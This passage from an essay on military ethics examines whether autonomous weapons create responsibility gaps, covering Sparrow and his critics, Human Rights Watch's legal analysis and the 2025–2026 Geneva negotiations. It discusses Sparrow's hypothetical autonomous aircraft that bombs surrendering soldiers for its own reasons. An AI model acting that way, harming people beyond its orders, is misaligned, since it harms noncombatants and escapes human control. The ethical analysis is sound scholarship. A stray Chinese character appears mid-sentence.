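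There is little evidence from actual wars. Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. AI guided the drones towards fuel canisters near a petrol station, without operator control. One drone went off course and killed three people who were running for shelter. Moffett calls this the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians. Interviewed for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow was not convinced that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen the type of target and the petrol station.

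A single attack can't show whether such drones are more dangerous to civilians than soldiers are, just as Andy's hallucinations can't show that Mefloquine is unsafe. The attack is also a poor example of deaths that no one is to blame for. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime, and if so, the people who chose the targets are to blame.

### Whether this refutes Sparrow

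Sparrow could accept most of this, because his premise condemns only weapons that typically leave no one responsible. A civilian death caused by a malfunction in a well-tested robot is much like one caused by a shell that lands off target, and Sparrow has no special objection to artillery. Simpson and Müller also have different machines in mind from Sparrow's. They think blameless deaths arise with machines that can't revise their own goals, such as an automated elevator, which is the kind of machine Matthias discusses. For a robot that chooses its own ends, they rely on their earlier argument that whoever arms it is negligent.

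Whether the blameless deaths are exceptions, though, depends on which deaths are counted. If a robot kills one civilian for every 100 combatants, civilian deaths are a small share of all the deaths it causes. But if the regulators, engineers and commanders have all done their duty, nobody is to blame for any of the civilian deaths. Sparrow writes about the "casualties" that a weapon causes, which suggests counting everyone, but his special concern for civilian deaths suggests counting only civilians. In that case, having no one to blame is the normal result of using a good robot.

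The drug company is responsible for Andy's hallucinations without being blameworthy, and an army might be responsible in the same way for the civilians its robots kill. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, points out that states already pay for deaths they did not order. After Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and went on a shooting rampage, the United States compensated the victims' families. If this kind of responsibility satisfies Sparrow's premise, simple robots can satisfy it too, and Simpson and Müller don't need to reject the premise. If the premise requires someone to blame, it also rules out artillery that sometimes misses through nobody's fault.

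Leveringhaus also challenges the premise more directly. Some philosophers think whether a killing is permissible depends on the killer's intentions. Others think it depends on whether the target has become liable to attack, for example by posing an unjust threat. On the second view, an agent that can't be held responsible may still be permitted to kill someone who is liable. This is a reason to doubt that someone must be responsible for every enemy soldier's death. The reasoning doesn't extend to civilians or soldiers who have surrendered, because they aren't liable to attack, and we most want someone to answer for their deaths.

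Simpson and Müller's two conditions don't mention autonomy, so one could try to extend them to Sparrow's aircraft. Civilians and surrendering soldiers would have a reason to prefer the aircraft if it killed fewer of them than human pilots do, even if it killed for reasons of its own. Sparrow would have to reply that we owe people more than a lower chance of being killed.

### Respect and convention

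Sparrow's premise rests mainly on Thomas Nagel's idea of respect. Nagel holds that even in war, what we do to people should express an attitude towards them that they could recognize, not just deal with the situation. Elke Schwarz connects this idea to responsibility in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs. On her account, being responsible means answering to somebody, which requires a relation between people in which those who suffer violence count as humans and not as data points.

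Simpson and Müller recognise that the charge of disrespect could be a more serious objection than the one about blame, because if killing people with robots is disrespectful in itself, even a perfectly reliable robot is impermissible. They reply that what counts as disrespect depends in large part on convention. Nagel himself remarks that in our culture a punch in the mouth is an insult as well as an injury. Artillery kills people at a distance, but familiarity has made it seem no less respectful than fighting face to face. Simpson and Müller expect the same to happen with robots, much as shoppers who disliked self-checkout terminals got used to them.

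Simpson and Müller give the same answer to people who feel a special horror at the thought of a robot hunting them, and who might even prefer a higher risk of being killed by a human. They accept that if enough people felt this way strongly enough, we should tolerate no mistakes by robots, but they don't expect the feeling to last.

This prediction doesn't justify using robots now. If what counts as disrespectful depends on convention, and most people currently think sending a robot to kill someone is disrespectful, then doing so is disrespectful for now.

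### Sparrow's second argument

Sparrow argues along these lines in *Robots and respect*. He first supposes that the robot itself does the killing. No human then decides whether this particular person should live or die, and the relation Nagel requires is missing. But this argument works only if the robot is an agent.

If the robot is only a tool, the officer who launches it does the killing. The officer won't know who the victims are, but neither will an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away. Sparrow concedes that a relation of respect may be possible in both cases, but he objects that robots are an insulting means of killing. He compares using them to mutilating corpses, which is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though the dead can't suffer. What counts as mutilation depends partly on custom, but the duty to respect the dead is more than a custom.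 He cites a 2013 survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and takes this to show that most people think such killing treats the victims like vermin.

Sparrow had used the word "vermin" in 2007, and he still relies on Nagel, but his later argument depends much less on responsibility. The earlier article claims that we disrespect our enemies if no one can answer for their deaths, while the later one claims that we may disrespect them even if the officer is fully responsible. The later argument therefore covers weapons that are mere tools, and critics can't defeat it by showing that the commander is responsible.

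The disadvantage is that the argument now depends on public opinion. Sparrow admits that it is "(much) weaker" than opponents of these weapons might like, though he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty banning them. In a note he accepts that if armies adopt robots anyway, people may get used to them, as they did to artillery and submarines, and the argument will then no longer apply. He doubts that familiarity with robots in civilian life would make people more accepting, and suspects that they will become more outraged, because they will want to keep the distinction between "us" and "them". His disagreement with Simpson and Müller is therefore largely about how people will feel.

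He also says that if the campaign for a ban succeeds, we will think it recognized something that was always true of these weapons. But it is hard to see what that could be if the campaign's failure might make the same weapons acceptable.

In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), Jenkins and Purves call Sparrow's contrast between robots and accepted weapons "illusory". They argue that robots do no worse than ordinary weapons at conveying respect. In a later paper with Michael Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they write that critics have had trouble explaining why it should matter much to a combatant whether the killer is a robot or a person. They also ask whether the objections to robots apply equally to long-distance weapons that humans guide.

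Sparrow had already noticed that the comparison might make us less comfortable with missiles and mines. He can also reply that customs don't have to be consistent, since burning a body can be an honour at a funeral and an outrage on a battlefield. But a custom that leads to deaths needs a better defence. In the interview with Jacobin, he found it hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can distinguish a tank from a tractor, and easier to see something wrong with an AI like Claude choosing targets. This suggests that the insult is related to how much the machine seems to decide, so the new argument may not be as independent of autonomy as it looks.

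Jenkins and Purves also argue that if an army may send soldiers, and sending robots would kill fewer civilians, then sending robots is compatible with respect. This resembles Simpson and Müller's first condition, and it is persuasive for civilians, since it is hard to see how choosing the weapon that kills more of them would respect them. But Sparrow is also concerned with the enemy soldiers whom the robots are meant to kill, and they gain nothing from the lower risk to civilians.

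Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. He holds that using one is "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives". But he grants that only the most uncompromising moralists would refuse to use one no matter how many lives were at stake. So even if it insults soldiers to kill them with robots, using robots could be right if it spared enough civilians.

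## The argument's use in campaigns, diplomacy and the wider debate about AI

Campaigners took up Sparrow's conclusion while philosophers were still arguing about his premise. In 2009 he helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which credits Sparrow and calls for a ban. They considered the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the robot itself, and found no fair and effective way to hold any of them responsible. Human Rights Watch then helped start the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots.

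### Whom a court could convict

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) turns the moral question of responsibility into a legal one: whom a court could convict, and whom the victims could sue, if a robot killed people unlawfully.

A commander who deliberately used a robot to massacre civilians would be guilty, but Human Rights Watch expects such cases to be rare. It thinks punishing a programmer who neither intended nor foresaw the killing would usually be unreasonable. The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. A robot is in some ways like a subordinate, but Human Rights Watch argues that it can't commit a crime because it can't have the necessary mental state, so the commander would have no crime to prevent or punish.

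Sparrow's aircraft has reasons for bombing the surrendering soldiers, whereas the robots Human Rights Watch describes choose their own targets but lack intentions. Human Rights Watch therefore can't borrow his claim that an agent's own choice relieves whoever gave the order of responsibility. It relies instead on how unpredictable the weapons would be and on how the law defines crimes. Its argument covers many more weapons than Sparrow's, but the problem it describes is easier to fix. Legislators could, without a theory of free will, make it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly.

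### Whom the victims could sue

A civil court can find someone liable for negligence without proof of intent, so victims might do better there. Human Rights Watch tests this on the United States, which is generally friendly to lawsuits and a leader in the technology. It finds that immunity is an almost insurmountable obstacle. Victims can't sue the US military over:

- its policy decisions, which would probably include the choice of weapons
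- what its forces do in combat in wartime
- acts committed in a foreign country.

The manufacturer is immune too if it followed the government's specifications and didn't deliberately mislead the military about the design. It is also immune from civil claims about acts committed in wartime.

Even without these immunities, the victims would have to show that the robot was defective. Civilian deaths don't prove that the robot failed to work as its makers intended, because a lawful attack can kill civilians. It would be hard to show that the design was bad, because the software is so complex and there may be no similar weapon to compare it with. A claim that the manufacturer should have given a better warning would also be difficult, because the general danger of a weapon that acts independently is obvious and its exact mistakes can't be predicted. Most victims of a war would also struggle to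 pay for a long lawsuit with many expert witnesses.

Most of these obstacles also apply to ordinary weapons. If a contractor builds a conventional guided bomb to the government's specifications and it kills a family, the relatives face the same immunities. The findings show that victims of American military action have little chance in American courts, which is a good reason to change the law but a weak reason to ban one type of weapon. The difficulty of proving a defect is more specific to robots, though it affects all complicated software.

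Human Rights Watch also considers a compensation scheme in which victims would have to prove only that they were harmed. It objects that paying victims neither punishes anyone nor shows that justice has been done, and so does not amount to accountability. After Staff Sergeant Bales's rampage, for example, the United States paid his victims' families but also sent him to prison for life. If a robot had done the same thing and nobody had been negligent, the families would have received only the money.

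### What governments have agreed about responsibility

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One says that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't be transferred to machines. Another requires states to ensure accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. In 2022 the convention's group of experts added that a state is responsible for any internationally wrongful act that involves these weapons. Victims' governments can therefore complain to that state, but a state can't be imprisoned.

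The group's chair then produced a working draft of rules, which delegates revised for two years. The December 2025 version, the UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling text* (2025), provides that states, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions about these weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

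Sparrow agrees that the machine can't be responsible, and concludes from this that in some cases nobody is. The drafters start from the same premise but conclude that humans still are. Their conclusion follows only if somebody must be responsible for every wrongful killing, which is the point in dispute. In 2019 governments said that humans *must* retain responsibility, which could be an instruction to avoid weapons that would make this impossible. The newer wording states that humans *do* remain responsible, whatever the weapon is like.

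The draft also makes people responsible only for "their decisions". Sparrow denied that the officer who sends out the aircraft is thereby responsible for the bombing, though he never denied that the officer is responsible for sending it. A diplomat could therefore sign the sentence without agreeing or disagreeing with him about the bombing.

Other parts of the draft are more practical. States must investigate possible violations and operate the weapons within a responsible chain of command. They should train the people who use the weapons and give them controls they can understand. These measures would expose careless officers and leave a record of who ordered what. But suppose a well-trained officer with excellent controls lawfully sends out Sparrow's aircraft, and it bombs the surrendering soldiers anyway. The investigators will know who gave the order but will still have to decide whether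 that officer is to blame.

The best answer to Sparrow is in a different section of the draft, on human control. Under it, states should make sure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate its effects. States should also limit the weapon's targets, the area and duration of its mission and the number of attacks it can make, and prevent it from changing its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. That last measure would exclude much of what worried Matthias about machines that keep learning after delivery. It would probably exclude Sparrow's aircraft as well, if deciding to terrorize the enemy counts as changing the mission. These rules would keep armies from using such machines, but they don't show that someone is responsible for what the machines do.

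Stop Killer Robots (2026) drew the same connection in a statement to the group in March, arguing that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. This is close to Sparrow's own view, and it means that the sentence about humans remaining responsible can hold only to the extent that the rules ensure such control.

### The outcome in 2026

Governments disagree about whether the law has a gap. In March 2026 the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that some states want new rules to bridge "supposed accountability gaps" in the laws of war, which place duties on states and individuals, not on machines. ThePrint reported that Russia and the United States were among those who replied that existing law is enough.

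The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, In den Bosch told delegates at the preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the report includes measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the United Nations transcript. One delegation had praised the draft during the last session for recognizing that accountability can't pass to machines, United Nations transcripts show.

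States agreed on the report's wording but not on what it requires. Just before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the report creates no new legal obligations. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, the delegate added that its references to "control and human judgment" do not require constant direct human control. Russia welcomed the report but said that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. If each state can do that, it can also decide how much control is enough to make its officers responsible.

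The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought the July draft was good enough to start negotiating a treaty. But in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it objected that the draft didn't ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Under that rule, a robot could still kill a tank crew trying to surrender, but nobody could lawfully send one to attack a column of soldiers on foot, so Sparrow's example would hardly arise.

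In November the parties met to decide what to do with the report. Early on Saturday 21 November, after five days of talks, they agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference president told AFP that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down" because it sets no clear path to a binding treaty.

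### The retribution gap

Philosophers have applied the argument to other machines, including driverless cars and medical software. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher added the psychological claim that when someone causes serious harm, people want to see a guilty party punished. As robots do more, he argued, they will cause more of the harm, and people will look for someone to punish. But the robot doesn't deserve punishment, and often its makers and users won't either. Danaher calls this mismatch the "retribution gap".

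This gap is harder to close than a gap in legal liability. A government can pass a law making manufacturers compensate victims for any damage their robots do, but no law can make a careful engineer deserve to suffer. Danaher warns that people may look for scapegoats, or lose confidence in a legal system that punishes nobody. He also sees an opportunity for those who think we should punish less, since robots might get us used to harm for which nobody goes to prison.

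Sparrow could accept all of this, but the two arguments give us different reasons to worry. Danaher's retribution gap exists because people want retribution, and it would disappear if they stopped wanting it. Sparrow thinks we owe it to our enemies that someone be responsible for killing them, even if nobody feels vengeful.

### Whether a gap would matter

Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, challenges pessimists about responsibility gaps to explain when the gaps occur and why they matter. He considers the two most important worries to be that the gaps have bad consequences and that they violate *jus in bello*, and he tries to answer both.

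The worry about consequences is easier to answer. Human Rights Watch fears that armies will be careless if courts can't punish anyone, but fines, licences and compulsory compensation give people reasons to be careful without requiring anyone to be blameworthy. The second worry, Sparrow's, is that we owe the dead a responsible person, and facts about incentives can't answer it. Someone who shares Königs's optimism has to deny that we owe them this, or say, with Simpson and Müller, that our duty to civilians is to make the danger to them as small as we can.

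Maximilian Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues against the pessimists that there is "responsibility abundance". Many people are responsible for the harm an AI system does, he says, and the difficulty is dealing with so many of them in practice. For a weapon, they include the programmers, the testers, the officials who approved it, the politicians who funded it and the officer who deployed it. A prosecutor may be unable to show what each of them contributed, and each can blame the others.

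This describes many real organizations better than Sparrow's argument does, and it suggests a different remedy. If the trouble is too many responsible people, an army needs good records and clearly assigned duties. If several people were a little careless, they can share the blame, but if they all did their jobs well, each may be answerable, in the sense of having to explain what they did, without anyone being blameworthy.

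The "Start Button" argument of 2025 is simpler, holding that choosing to activate a system is enough to give a person control over what it does. Himmelreich requires that a commander's order settle whether an outcome occurs, while this argument requires only that the commander could have left the machine switched off.

That is plausible as a claim about control. If you let a dangerous dog off its lead, you can't excuse yourself by saying that the dog chose whom to bite. But responsibility requires knowledge as well as control. The man who started a treadmill by pressing what he thought was a light switch也 chose to press it, and we excuse him because he had no way of knowing what it would do. The appeal to the start button is therefore strongest where the person had fair warning of the danger. Sparrow would also object that the argument proves too much. An officer who orders a human soldier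 into battle could have kept the soldier at home, but we don't usually conclude that the officer controls whatever crimes the soldier commits.

### Whom people actually blame

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's example, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, and asked for their moral judgments. The participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. In general, they showed a strong desire for retribution, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody is responsible.

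This is good evidence for the psychological half of Danaher's argument. Danaher worries about scapegoats, and the obvious scapegoat is a human who had little control. But the evidence also suggests a danger he did not stress. If people readily blame the weapon, an army might escape some of the criticism it deserves by pointing to the machine.

The experiment can't show who is actually responsible. People can be wrong about blame, as medieval courts were when they put pigs on trial. Some participants may have called the weapon "responsible" when they meant little more than that it caused the deaths, or that something was badly wrong with it.

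Still, Sparrow appeals to our sense of fairness when he says it would be unjust to blame the officer, so it matters whether other people share that sense. These participants blamed the humans less because of the machine, as Sparrow would expect, but they still blamed them somewhat. That fits the view that the officer bears reduced responsibility better than Sparrow's view that the officer bears none for the killing. The participants also saw less of a responsibility gap than he does, because they were willing to blame a machine that he thinks nobody could meaningfully punish.

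### When a human approves the target

Sparrow noted in 2007 that the responsibility problem can arise even when a human makes the final decision, if that human depends on an AI system to identify the enemy.

Armies now use such systems. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

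If the officers' account is right, there are plenty of people to blame, because someone decided that 20 seconds was enough and someone accepted a known error rate of one in ten. This is the kind of negligence Simpson and Müller have in mind, and it would be perverse to call it a responsibility gap.

A careful army poses a harder problem. Suppose its system is wrong once in a thousand cases, and its officers spend an hour on each target but get nearly all their information from that system. An officer who approves a wrong target has control in every sense anyone has proposed, because nothing happens without the officer's approval, but does not know that the target is wrong. Requiring a human to approve each attack therefore addresses the control condition but not the epistemic condition.

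The Geneva talks do little about this. The December 2025 draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, so a system that recommends a target and waits for approval falls outside it. The draft's instruction that states guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, applies only to the weapons the draft covers. After the November decision, the director of Stop Killer Robots complained that armies were already using AI "in the targeting cycle".

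More time and better training would help officers only if they also had an independent way to check the machine's recommendations. Without one, an officer can tell the victims' relatives that the system recommended the target and is usually right, but not why it picked this person.
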